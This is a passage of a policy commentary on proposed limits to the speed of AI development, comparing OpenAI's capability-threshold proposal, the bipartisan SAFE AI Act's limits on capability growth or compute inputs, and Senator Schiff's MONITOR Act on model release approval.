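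Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while insisting that companies must keep building smarter AI. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. Stephen Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a threshold could cause a long delay if the safeguards weren't ready. But limiting how capable AI may become is different from limiting how fast it gets there, and the speed matters more for society's ability to adapt.

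A draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit the speed of AI development. It comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it on 19 November as a set of federal safety requirements that states could strengthen. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the draft would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research.

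Limiting the inputs to training could have quite different results from limiting capabilities. Suppose the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year, but the government only lets the largest training runs double each year. After three years, developers would have enough computing power for runs eight times as large as the rules allow. If the limit ended overnight, the largest runs could immediately grow by as much as they normally would in a year and a half. A limit on capabilities would also cover gains from better algorithms, but regulators would need reliable tests of ability, and companies could still build up spare chips. With either kind of limit, raising it gradually would be much safer than removing it all at once.

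A law's effect also depends on whether it restricts the release of models or their development. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a rival proposal, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If a company kept training better models while it waited, the public could get the rarer, larger jumps in capability that gradual release is meant to avoid. The SAFE AI Act handles this problem better, because government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used them internally and before the public got them.

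The SAFE AI Act would let the government order an emergency halt almost as soon as it passed, but most of the Act's other measures would not start for 18 months. If OpenAI kept up its pace from April to November 2026, it would release seven more leading models in that time.
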